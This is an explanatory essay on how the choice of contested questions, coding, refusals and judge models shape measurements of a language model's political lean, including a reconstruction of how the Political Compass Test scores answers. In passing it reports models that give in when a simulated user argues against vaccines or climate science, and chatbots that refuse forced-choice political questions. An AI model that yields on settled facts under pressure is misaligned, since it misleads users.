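# Choosing which questions count as contested when measuring a language model's political lean

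## What a political-lean score is and how the questions enter it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on one. People ask these products about elections, taxes and abortion, so researchers, journalists, AI companies and now governments want to know whether the replies favour one side of politics. They often report the result as a single number or a position on a left-right scale, which they call the model's political lean.

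A measurer can't ask a model about everything, so every measurement starts from a list of questions that someone judged to be politically contested. Contested roughly means that more than one answer has political support or is reasonable, though measurers use different criteria. Each question, statement or request on the list is an item, and the item set is the full list of items whose answers the measurer combines into one result. A stance is the position that a single answer takes on a single issue. Lean most commonly means the direction and size of those stances, averaged over the item set.

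### From answers to a number

The measurer chooses issues, writes one or more items on each, puts the items to the model, codes every answer as left or right, and then weights and averages the codes. Suppose the codes run from −1 (as far left as the scale goes) to +1 (as far right). The score is then

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the coded stance on issue $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that issue. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps $L$ between −1 and +1 however long the list is. If every weight is 1, $L$ is an ordinary average.

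Selecting the questions is itself a weighting decision. $L$ would be the same if the sum ran over every political issue and each issue not on the list had weight zero. Leaving an issue out is more drastic than most later adjustments, because even the most extreme stance on that issue would not change $L$.

Here is a constructed example. The numbers are invented and describe no real model.

| Issue | Coded stance | What the sign means here |
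|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | −0.8 | strongly for the tax |
| Abortion access | −0.6 | for access |
| Police funding | −0.1 | very slightly for less funding |
| Rent control | +0.5 | against rent control |
| Nuclear power | +0.4 | for nuclear power |
| Free trade | +0.3 | for free trade |

One analyst tests the first three issues, gets an average of −0.5, and reports a left-leaning model. A second analyst, who cares more about housing, energy and trade, tests the last three, gets +0.4, and reports a right-leaning model. The average across all six is −0.05, which most people would call no lean. Both analysts calculated correctly and the model did not change between tests, so the scores differ only because the analysts chose different issues. Of the 20 ways to pick three of the six issues, 11 give a left-leaning score, 8 give a right-leaning score, and 1 (carbon tax, rent control and free trade)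 gives exactly zero.

The stances in this example were chosen to fall on both sides of zero, from −0.8 to +0.5, so selecting different issues can flip the sign of the score. A weighted average always lies within the range of the individual stances. If all of a model's stances were on the left, the choice among those issues could change how far left it seemed, but could not make it look right-wing.

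Real models do seem to vary across issues in something like this way. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 people in the United States rate AI answers on 20 issues. On average the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but on a few issues most of the models' defaults came out on the conservative side, and Grok switched sides from issue to issue. (They measured lean by readers' approval and not by stance, so this is only indirect support for the example.)

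Issues can also end up with unequal weights without anyone setting them. Suppose the item set has three items on the carbon tax, three on abortion and one on each of the other issues, and the analyst averages over items. The documentation could truthfully state that all items count equally, but the carbon tax and abortion would each have three times the weight of any other issue. This changes the constructed model's score from −0.05 to −0.31.

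Whoever builds the score also chooses the sign of each stance. The table codes support for free trade as right-wing. An American analyst in 2026, when the Republican president favours tariffs, could defend the opposite coding, which would make the six-issue score −0.15.

Even a score near zero is weak evidence of moderation. The average absolute value of the six stances is 0.45, yet a model that gave a middling answer to every question would get about the same score as this one, despite answering the carbon tax question very differently. Each measurement also has a zero point, the result it treats as neutral. Stray and colleagues object that researchers who give opinion tests to models do not argue that the test's zero should count as neutral.

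### Collecting and coding the answers

Researchers collect answers in two main formats. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed options, as in a multiple-choice survey. Scoring is then nearly automatic because each option, such as "strongly agree", has a number assigned in advance. With an open-ended request, the model replies in free text. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but a person or another AI model then has to classify or rate the reply.

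Producing a forced-choice score can involve many steps. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Brookings Institution gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and is common in this research, and a 16-question quiz from the polling organisation Pew Research Center. The researchers put each question in a new chat window and told the chatbot to choose the option it found most appropriate. If it refused, they repeated up to five times that it had to choose one of the options, and nearly all the chatbots complied after one or two reminders. They ran every question three times and entered the most frequent answer into the quiz, or the median if all three differed. Because they entered only one answer per question, a chatbot's final position doesn't show how often its answers varied. Arya, a chatbot that the social media company Gab tuned to be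 conservative, varied its answers on 42.5% of the questions.

Brookings found a result similar to the constructed example with a real model. Grok's answers to the Political Compass Test had moved clearly to the right since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz placed Grok on the left, as an "establishment liberal". The two quizzes were given with the same prompting but had different questions. Question selection may not fully explain the different results, because Pew's quiz also sorts people into types along one dimension, while the Political Compass Test has two.

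When a model refuses a question, the formula has no stance to use for it. In the Brookings tests, Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. The measurer can drop a refused item, which sets its weight to zero, or code the refusal as a stance of 0. If the constructed model refused to answer on the carbon tax and abortion, dropping those two issues would give a score of +0.28, and coding them as zeros would give +0.18. Either way, a model that scored −0.05 would look right-leaning only because of which questions it refused. Refusals do cluster by topic. On the Pew quiz item for rating Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, Brookings found that nearly every chatbot gave both parties a 50 or did not respond.

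The two formats can produce very different results for one company's models. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by the design studio Convovo, which TechCrunch reported on in October 2026. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%.

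A few days later, a Princeton group had 160 ChatGPT users ask their own accounts election questions, with no instruction to choose (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Two AI judges rated each reply from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

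These results are compatible. Convovo used the developer interface, and OpenAI objected that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The forced-choice test shows which side the model picks when it must pick one, and the open-ended test shows what users mostly get. Someone studying influence on voters should probably care more about the open-ended test, while someone studying the dispositions training left in the model has a reason to look at the forced-choice test.

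In the Princeton test, $s_i$ also depended slightly on who was asking. When ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. A test that uses only blank accounts can't detect this shift.

When a model answers in free text, its score can also vary with the judge that grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 re-graded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had already graded. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as fair to both sides even though one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

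### Three things that people call lean

Political lean can also mean unequal treatment of the two sides, which is different from the stance a model expresses. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another asks for an essay against them. A model could decline to give its opinion on guns and still write the first essay with conviction and fill the second with caveats. The opposite of this kind of lean is even-handedness, which means giving equally good help to requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic tests for it with pairs of prompts that cover one topic from opposing perspectives. For each topic, the measurer compares how well the model served the two requests, without having to code a stance.

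Lean can also mean slant as readers perceive it, which is measured from their reactions to the text. Stray and colleagues asked people on both sides of each issue whether they approved of an answer, and compared the two groups' approval. A reply that takes no position and gives each side a paragraph might still strike one side as slanted, perhaps because it makes that side's case badly. Even a reply without slant may not win approval, since a flat refusal may favour nobody and also please nobody.

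The same formula works for all three, with $s_i$ standing for a stance, a difference in treatment or a gap in approval, so the choice of issues matters for each. But a model can do well on one and badly on another. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, reported the results of Anthropic's paired test: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Grok 4 scored near the top, yet about a year later a newer Grok named the Republican in 92% of Convovo's forced choices. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but a single version could produce both results, since a model can help both sides equally well and still name the same party's candidate whenever it must name one.

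### Why the number has consequences

In the United States, a vendor can now lose a government contract if its model is politically biased. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

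The order does not specify which questions would show a violation. The only ideology named in it is diversity, equity and inclusion, with examples such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a tester drew questions only from those examples, the set would be about race and sex, and taxes, guns and trade would not count toward the score.

The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It repeats the two principles but omits the mention of diversity programmes. Agencies must ask every vendor for a usage policy, a summary card describing the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also request the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, and the memo gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example. It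 contains no list of topics and no passing score. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. In an acquisition letter also titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the Department of Energy (2026) requires a bias testing plan and warns that non-compliance may end the contract. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with template contract language and a reminder that compliance is mandatory.

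The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing for much of the government, softened the wording of its new AI contract clause. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments are mostly gone. But the government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Vendors must also report any material change that makes a model's output more biased within seven days.

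AI companies also publish their own tests. Anthropic's uses paired prompts, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, which the company drew from US party platforms and culturally salient issues such as parenting. When Anthropic released its test, it conceded that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), and Brookings knew of no industry-wide benchmark. So under the budget office's guidance, a vendor can use results from questions it wrote to show an agency that its model is neutral.

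## Deciding what makes a question contested

A vendor that writes its own neutrality test must first decide which questions count as contested. A question might count because public opinion is evenly split, the parties' voters are far apart, the parties openly fight over it, it is among the issues people care about most, or evidence and argument haven't settled it. In practice, many item sets rely on the judgement of a few curators, or of a language model the curators used as a filter. The same question often counts as contested under one criterion but not another, so the choice of criterion can change the score.

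### Even splits and partisan gaps

Under the simplest criterion, a question is contested when the public divides about evenly on it. Applying this criterion requires only one poll and a threshold, such as support between 40% and 60%. It doesn't require a theory of left and right, so it works as well in a country with twelve parties as in one with two.

An even split in public opinion is a flawed test of whether a question is contested, because the split may have nothing to do with politics. People may divide evenly over whether to keep changing the clocks twice a year, but if they divide evenly inside both parties, neither answer is left-wing or right-wing, and a model's stance can't be scored as either. The test also excludes questions on which a third of the public strongly disagrees with the rest.

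The partisan gap is the difference between how two parties' supporters answer the same question. It solves the sign problem because it shows which answer goes with which party, but it creates other problems. The hypothetical figures below assume two parties with equally many supporters and no other voters.

| Pattern of opinion | Support in party A | Support in party B | Overall support | Partisan gap | Do the party majorities disagree? |
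|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split inside both parties | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | No |
| Shared majority | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points | No |
| Narrow opposition | 55% | 45% | 50% | 10 points | Yes |
| Polarised | 95% | 5% | 50% | 90 points | Yes |

Under an even-split rule, three of these questions look identical, although one has no partisan content and another divides the parties almost completely. A rule that requires a gap of at least 30 points would admit the shared-majority question and reject the narrow-opposition one, which seems backwards if "contested" means that the two sides want different things. It would also count a model that supports the shared-majority proposal as leaning towards party A, even though 60% of party B's supporters support the proposal too.

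A stricter measurer could require both a large gap and opposing majorities. Only the polarised pattern, of the four, would meet both requirements, so the list of contested questions would be shorter and would make politics look more divided than it does to most voters.

### Conflict between parties, and salience

A measurer can use the parties' platforms, bills and votes instead of polls, as OpenAI did with the platforms. These public records are easy to check and usually show which side holds which position.

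Parties also fight over questions on which their voters mostly agree. In March 2021 the US House of Representatives passed a bill requiring background checks on private gun sales by 227 votes to 203, with only eight Republicans in favour. A Pew survey the next month found that 92% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported such checks. The question is therefore contested if judged by the vote, but not if judged by the poll. Party leaders also sometimes agree on something that divides the public, and a list of contested questions built from platforms and votes will miss it.

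Salience is how much an issue matters to the public, or how often it comes up, at a given time. It seems better suited to setting the weight $w_i$ of an issue than to deciding whether the issue belongs on the list. There is a good practical reason to consider salience, since a slant on something people ask about every day reaches more of them than a slant on an obscure treaty. IssueBench, for instance, takes its issues from real chat logs. But salience does not measure disagreement, and inflation can be the public's top worry without any party being in favour of it.

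Which questions count as contested also depends on whose attention the measurer considers. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) needed 50 controversial topics for people to debate with a chatbot. They scored candidates from 0 to 5 on a "life relevance index" that combined familiarity, frequency in daily life and emotional appeal. Whether AI should grade student essays scored 5, and whether NATO should admit Ukraine scored 2. The index suits an experiment whose participants had to keep a debate going for ten minutes, but using it to choose questions for measuring political lean would exclude much of foreign policy.

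### Reasonable disagreement and the argument over what to teach

Philosophers of education have spent decades on a closely related problem. They ask how a teacher should decide which questions to present as settled and which to present as open, laying out several views without endorsing one.

In 1981, the British philosopher Robert Dearden proposed that a matter is controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. He rejected the "behavioural" criterion, which counts a question as controversial whenever people disagree about it, because it puts no limit on how few people can create a controversy or how poor their reasons may be. Under that criterion, a small number of Holocaust deniers could turn the Holocaust into an open question.

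Michael Hand named this the epistemic criterion and defended it in a 2008 article. He argues that schooling should above all make pupils able and willing to think rationally, and that a teacher who presents a question as open when evidence or argument has settled it misinforms pupils about how well each side is supported. Hand applies the criterion to moral questions as well as factual ones. For example, he has argued that schools should teach that homosexuality is not morally wrong, because the arguments that it is wrong fail.

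The epistemic criterion appeals to measurers because a party can't make a fact contested just by denying it. But someone has to decide what reason has settled, which is dangerous for moral questions. Progressive measurers might drop same-sex marriage as settled, while conservative ones might drop abortion because they think the moral case against it is decisive, and each group would sincerely consider its remaining list fair.

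Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied political discussion in American schools, prefer a political criterion. They treat an issue as open when it appears on ballots, in courts and legislatures, in party platforms or in political movements. But Hess told Michigan Public in 2015 that some issues are settled and that teachers should teach them that way. In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, she defined settled issues as questions with "broad-based agreement that a particular decision is well-warranted". She and McAvoy also separate empirical questions from policy questions, so a class could treat the cause of global warming as settled and the response to it as open.

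The political criterion lets researchers classify questions without judging moral arguments, and it lets a question's status change as politics changes. The main objection is to that flexibility. If a well-funded movement put women's right to vote back on the ballot, the question would have plenty of political traction, but it's hard to see why that alone should make "no" a reasonable answer.

Emily Robertson, another philosopher of education, considers a matter most controversial when it meets four conditions, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's summary. Two of these are that the dispute is persistent and people are emotionally invested in it, and that it involves matters of public concern. A disagreement between experts and a significant part of the public meets three of the four conditions, including these two, while a disagreement solely among experts meets neither of them.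 Her scheme has a separate category for disputes such as the one over human-caused warming, where the experts agree and much of the public doesn't.

Others accept the epistemic criterion only in part. *The Controversy Over Controversies* (Warnick and Spencer Smith, 2014) calls for flexibility and for "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher can argue for a view while keeping the discussion open. *The Epistemic Criterion* (Cooling, 2014) disputes using the criterion as the sole test of whether an issue is controversial. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) defends the criterion for "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments.

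Political philosophers also disagree about the criterion. Public reason liberals hold that the state should act on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, and they would apply the criterion only within those limits. Tillson (2023) replies in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that their own motives support applying it without that restriction. Hand still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2026), which reviews the objections raised in the intervening years.

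The analogy with teaching is limited, because someone measuring political lean can list a question without implying, as a teacher who treats it as open would, that both answers are equally good. To describe only which party's voters a model resembles, a gap between the parties in a poll is enough reason to include a question, even a question of fact. The epistemic criterion becomes important when someone treats a score of zero as the target, because a model then has to move towards the middle on every listed question to improve its score. Government buyers and AI companies mostly use the scores as targets.

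Soft-directive teaching also suggests a middle category, which yes-or-no lists lack, for questions where the evidence favours one side but serious objections remain. On these questions, a grader could expect the model to give both the better-supported view and the objections, and count a lean only if the model left out either.

### Curators and language models as filters

Most lists start with too many candidates and have to be cut. Jiang and colleagues removed topics that were too technical, out of date, one-sided or purely factual. Reviewers then adjusted the wording wherever one stance was much stronger. This rewording to some extent made the questions contested, which was legitimate in a debate study but would be awkward in a measurement of lean.

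Researchers increasingly use a language model to narrow a list of candidate topics. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) needed topics for training a model to treat left and right alike. They started with about 1,000 entries from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model then checked whether people have strong opposing views on each topic and whether it has a clear left–right dimension in "US/Western politics". About 500 topics met both requirements.

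The prompt for this filter lists abortion, gun control, taxation, LGBTQ+ rights and gender equality among the topics that qualify. The model must reject pure science or history with no policy dimension, entertainment and sports disputes, technical debates, and regional conflicts "without clear US left/right mapping". For each topic that passes, the model also writes a short summary of what left-leaning and right-leaning people typically believe. The same model call therefore determines both whether a question is contested and what its two sides are.

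The rule on regional conflicts is sensible for a US measurement. Kashmir has no obvious left or right answer in American politics, so the formula couldn't give the question a sign. But for a chatbot with users in India and Pakistan, it may be among the most important questions to test. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, made nearly the opposite selection. Their 24 issues include Kashmir, the Kuril Islands dispute between Japan and Russia, and the Aegean dispute between Greece and Turkey. Their main stated reasons for the selection are that these issues are widely debated online and that earlier research neglected them.

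The first item on Alali and colleagues' list is whether women should have the same rights as men. All nine models answered yes. This item should not be on the list under the epistemic criterion, and in the United States it would fail a poll-based test as well. But the models' agreement can't be the reason for dropping it, since models may agree because a question is settled or because they share a slant. All nine also sided with the Palestinians when asked which side is justified in the Israel–Palestine conflict, a question that sharply divides American voters.

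Human curation can be just as debatable. Phan and colleagues chose 50 left–right pairs by hand for evaluation rather than training. Some are familiar political opposites, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Others pair empathy with logic, or the grocery chain Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. "Is logic good?" is probably not a contested question in any of the senses above, and many people on the left would object to coding logic as right-wing, though such pairs may be recognisable cultural signals.

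In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected politicians' posts from X and used a small language model to find the controversial ones. The prompt defined a controversial post as one likely to create disagreement, criticism, polarisation or opposing reactions, which is close to the behavioural criterion that Dearden rejected. The filter kept 30,226 posts, about two thirds of those it screened.

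Two people independently labelled a test sample of 200 posts. Their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even people with written instructions don't fully agree on what is controversial. They then settled on final labels through discussion. By those labels, 86% of the posts the model flagged were controversial, but it found only 65% of the controversial posts. The 35% it missed would do little harm if they were spread evenly between the sides, but they could shift the measured lean if the model overlooked one side's quieter way of arguing more often than the other's. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this.

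### Eight questions under the six criteria

The table below applies the criteria to eight questions in the United States. The figures come from Gallup and Pew surveys between 2018 and 2025. They are good enough to compare the criteria, but anyone building an item set should replace the older ones, especially on vaccines. A question passes the even-split test if overall support is between 40% and 60%, and the gap test if the parties differ by at least 30 points. The entries for party conflict, salience and reasonable disagreement are judgements. The last column gives the likely result of Phan and colleagues' prompt, based on its wording.

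| Question | Agree: all / Democrats / Republicans | Even split | Partisan gap | Party conflict | Salience | Reasonable disagreement | Topic-filter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases (Pew, 2024) | 63 / 85 / 41% | No | Yes (44) | Yes | High | Yes | Keep |
| The law should recognise same-sex marriage (Gallup, 2025) | 68 / 88 / 41% | No | Yes (47) | Partly | Low | Disputed | Keep |
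| Government should tax companies on their carbon emissions (Pew, 2020) | 73 / 89 / 55% | No | Yes (34) | Yes | Low | Yes | Keep |
| Private gun sales should require background checks (Pew, 2021) | 81 / 92 / 70% | No | No (22) | Yes | Medium | Yes | Keep |
| Sympathise more with Israelis than with Palestinians (Gallup, 2025) | 46 / 21 / 75% | Yes | Yes (54) | Partly | High | Yes | Unclear |
| Human activity is the main cause of global warming (Gallup, 2018) | 64 / 89 / 35% | No | Yes (54) | Yes | Medium | No | Probably keep |
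| The benefits of the childhood measles vaccine outweigh its risks (Pew, 2023) | 88% overall | No | No (at most about 24) | Partly | Medium | No | Unclear |
| It is important for women to have equal rights with men (Pew, 2020) | 97% overall | No | No (at most about 6) | No | Low | No | Probably keep |

For the last two rows, the overall figure is enough to limit the gap between the parties. If both parties have the same number of supporters and overall support is $p$ percent, the gap is largest when one party is unanimously in favor. The other party's support is then $2p - 100$ percent, and the gap is $200 - 2p$ points. The gap is therefore at most 24 points at 88% overall support and 6 points at 97%.

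Only the Israel question passes the even-split test. Abortion, which most Americans would probably name first as a contested question, fails it by three points. Five of the eight questions pass the gap test, including the one on the carbon tax, even though a majority of each party supported the tax.

The tests conflict most sharply on the cause of global warming. It ties with Israel for the largest partisan gap in the table, but it is also one of the questions the evidence has most clearly settled. Equal rights for women fails every test based on opinion, politics or argument, but the filter would probably still keep it because the prompt lists gender equality as an example of a qualifying topic.

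Same-sex marriage is partway between contested and settled. Support for it differs by 47 points between Democrats and Republicans, yet 39 House Republicans voted for the 2022 law that protects it. Someone applying Hand's criterion would probably remove it from the contested questions, while someone applying Hess's might hesitate.

A small change of topic can also affect how contested a question is. In Pew's 2023 survey, 85% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school. A set of questions labelled "vaccines" could therefore contain a factual question with a broad consensus or a policy question with a 28-point gap.

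### Facts that divide parties

A question of fact that divides the parties is hard to handle because both including it and excluding it can mislead. Suppose an item set has eight value questions, on which a model's stances average exactly zero, and two factual questions on which most supporters of the right-wing party hold a false belief. A model that answers both factual questions correctly gets a stance of −1 on each, because the correct answer is the one that left-wing voters give. Its score is

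$$L = \frac{8 \times 0 + 2 \times (-1)}{10} = -0.2$$

and the measurer reports a left-leaning model. If the model got one fact right and the other wrong it would score zero. A company that trained its model to reach zero on this list would be training it to be wrong half the time.

One solution is to leave out factual questions, as in the PARETO benchmark, which includes only value questions. This protects accuracy, but a model can slant a reader's impression without stating anything false. For example, it could describe the damage from climate change at length and never mention the cost of cutting emissions, or do the reverse. A benchmark with no factual questions won't detect either kind of slant.

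Another solution is to keep factual questions in the test but report them separately. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38 topics for a Brazilian test into four groups: 15 on values and politics, 6 on scientific consensus, 6 on philosophy and 11 on Brazil's economy. The science group includes vaccine safety, the cause of climate change and whether ivermectin works against COVID-19. A simulated user either asked each model for its opinion over five turns or argued with it without asking. The researchers then checked whether the model kept to one side regardless of what the user believed.

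The models overwhelmingly gave the scientific answer when asked directly, but some gave in when the simulated user argued against vaccines, climate science or evolution. The separate band was useful because a single average over all 38 topics would have mixed this failure of accuracy under pressure with political opinion.

The overall figures combine contested topics with settled science topics, where holding a position simply means being right. Claude Opus 4.6 held a consistent position on 21 of the 38 topics (55%) under direct questioning, including all six science topics. Without those six, the figure would be 15 out of 32 (47%).

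The boundary between the bands is also debatable. Nogueira and colleagues put two largely factual disputes in the political band: whether the attacks in Brasília on 8 January 2023 were an attempted coup, and whether printed ballots are safer than electronic voting. Both belong there under the political criterion, since Brazilian parties fight over them, but they might not under the epistemic criterion. In September 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of attempting a coup, and anyone measuring political lean has to decide how far the court's finding settles a question that his supporters still dispute.

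Accuracy and political lean may be linked in training as well as in scoring. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to rate true statements above false ones. Reward models score possible replies while a language model is being developed. The trained models also tended to rate left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. The effect was strong on climate and energy, where the parties disagree about facts, but also on labour unions, where it's less obvious which facts would explain it. It was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. The result does not show that the left is right about policy, or how much of the lean came from the facts and how much from other patterns in the data.

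Phan and colleagues took this finding as a reason to correct models after training. In one part of their method, a judge model compares a reply with two reference replies on the same topic, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The reply earns the most reward when it falls midway between them. This is a defensible idea of balance for value questions, but on a factual question the truth may be much nearer to one of the references. Rewarding the midpoint could then produce false balance, which the researchers include as a form of bias in their own list of manipulation techniques. They acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position.

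Their filter doesn't keep the two kinds of question apart. It rejects purely scientific questions only if they have no policy dimension, and most facts that divide parties have one. In an example on climate policy, the summary of the right's position covers market solutions, scepticism of costly regulation and energy independence. But one of the example prompts about the right concerns how bad "climate change denial" is for the planet, which turns a dispute over policy into a dispute over fact.

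Another technique on the same list, comparing how often a model hedges, is a more promising way to test facts. Suppose a measurer picks some well-established facts that are awkward for the left, such as nuclear power's low death rate per unit of electricity, and others that are awkward for the right, such as the human cause of global warming. If the model adds caveats to 40% of its answers about the first group and 10% of its answers about the second, that 30-point gap shows it treats the two sides differently, even if every answer is true. The comparison is fair only if the evidence for the two groups is about equally strong, so the measurer still has to justify the choice of facts.

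## Ready-made quizzes: the Political Compass Test and its relatives

Researchers measuring a model's political lean can use an existing quiz instead of deciding for themselves which questions are contested. The usual choice is the Political Compass Test, a free quiz that went online in 2001. Using it saves a lot of work, but it also means accepting its author's decisions about what to ask, how much each answer counts and where the political centre lies. Outside researchers have had to work out some of these decisions for themselves.

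### What the test asks and who wrote it

The test has 62 statements: 7 about the respondent's country and the world, 14 about the economy, 18 about personal social values, 12 about wider society, 5 about religion and 6 about sex. They range from "The rich are too highly taxed" to "Astrology accurately explains many things". For each one the respondent picks strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The site returns two coordinates between −10 and +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). A respondent at (−5, −5) is in the left-libertarian quadrant, where most language models end up.

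Little is publicly known about who wrote the Political Compass Test. Its website describes the test as applicable to "all democracies" and credits the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, the psychologist Hans Eysenck and the philosopher Theodor Adorno with groundbreaking work in the field. The copyright notice names Pace News Ltd and starts in 2001, but the page doesn't name an author or explain how the statements were chosen. An old copy of Wikipedia's article, iiab.live's *The Political Compass*, traces Pace News to a New Zealand company whose director is the political journalist Wayne Brittenden, and attributes the site to him, citing the New York Times. My Democracy School's *The Political Compass* (2022) adds a professor of social history as a second author, but doesn't name the professor or give a source.

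An outsider therefore can't tell what criterion, if any, the author used to decide which questions were contested, or whether anyone tried the statements on a sample of people first. An American choosing questions today would pick a different set. Of the eight US questions compared in the previous section, only abortion appears in roughly the same form, and nothing in the test is about guns, vaccines or Israel. Six statements are about how companies treat the public, but only one is about how much tax anyone should pay.

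### How 62 answers become two coordinates

The site keeps its weights private, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out from the outside. They generated 372 complete sets of random answers, submitted each set to the site and recorded the two coordinates that came back. They then assumed that each coordinate is a plain sum,

$$C = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{62} f_i(a_i)$$

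where $a_i$ is the respondent's answer to statement $i$, $f_i(a_i)$ is the number of points that this answer adds or subtracts, and $c_0$ is a constant. With four options for each of 62 statements, there are 248 possible values of $f$ on each axis. Many turned out to be zero or mirror images of one another, so 50 numbers were enough to describe the economic axis and 112 the social axis.

To check the result, they fitted the model on 322 of the answer sets and used it to predict the coordinates of the other 50. The predictions missed by about 0.003 points on a 20-point axis, roughly the error that rounding to two decimals alone would produce. So the score is almost certainly a plain sum, in which no answer changes how much another one counts.

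They found 18 statements that affect the economic coordinate, 43 that affect the social coordinate and none that affect both. The remaining statement, which says that a genuine free market needs limits on monopoly-building by "predator multinationals", counts for nothing. Debevc and colleagues confirmed this on the site by trying all four answers to it and getting the same coordinates each time. (An earlier reconstruction by another group counted 17 economic and 45 social statements.)

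| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average change between a statement's extreme answers | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Smallest and largest such change | 0.75 and 1.38 | 0.36 and 0.57 |
| Statements on which agreeing moves the score one way / the other | 9 / 9 | 12 / 31 |
| Standard deviation of the score under random answering | 1.98 points | 1.24 points |

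An economic answer counts more than twice as much as a social one because both axes are 20 points long, but the economic axis has 18 statements and the social axis has 43. That works out to 1.11 points per economic statement and 0.47 per social statement.

If a model switches from strongly agreeing to strongly disagreeing with three economic statements that all point the same way, its economic score changes by 3 × 1.11, or about 3.3 points, which is a sixth of the axis. The change is closer to 4 points if the three are among the most heavily weighted. The model would have to reverse about seven social answers to move 3.3 points on the social axis.

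Anyone can check how the test scores a single statement by changing that answer and keeping the others the same. In the message board thread *Political Compass says Obama is on the far right*, a user changed one answer, on astrology, from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The user's social score rose 0.46 points, from −4.31 to −3.85. Believing in astrology therefore moves a person's score slightly toward authoritarian, although the user thought believers were more common on "the hippy left".

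The test also gives some subjects a lot of weight by repeating them, as in the earlier example with three items on a carbon tax. Five of the six statements about companies count towards the score. If all five are on the economic axis, as their wording suggests, they make up more than a quarter of that axis.

### What a score near the centre means

A model that answers at random lands at the centre on average, because the points for the four options on each statement balance out. But with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis, roughly a third of random runs would land more than 2 points left or right of centre, far enough for a careless reader to mistake the result for a political lean.

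Strongly agreeing with every statement gives a score near zero on the economic axis, because agreement pushes the score left on nine statements and right on nine. On the social axis, agreement pushes the score one way on 12 statements and the other way on 31. The 19 statements that don't cancel out each move the score 0.235 points from the middle, or about 4.5 points in total.

Debevc and colleagues report nearly this displacement, 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end, but for a model that always strongly disagrees. They probably have the direction reversed. Most of the social statements express the authoritarian view ("I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong"), so agreeing with all of them should give the authoritarian score, and disagreeing should give a libertarian score of the same size.

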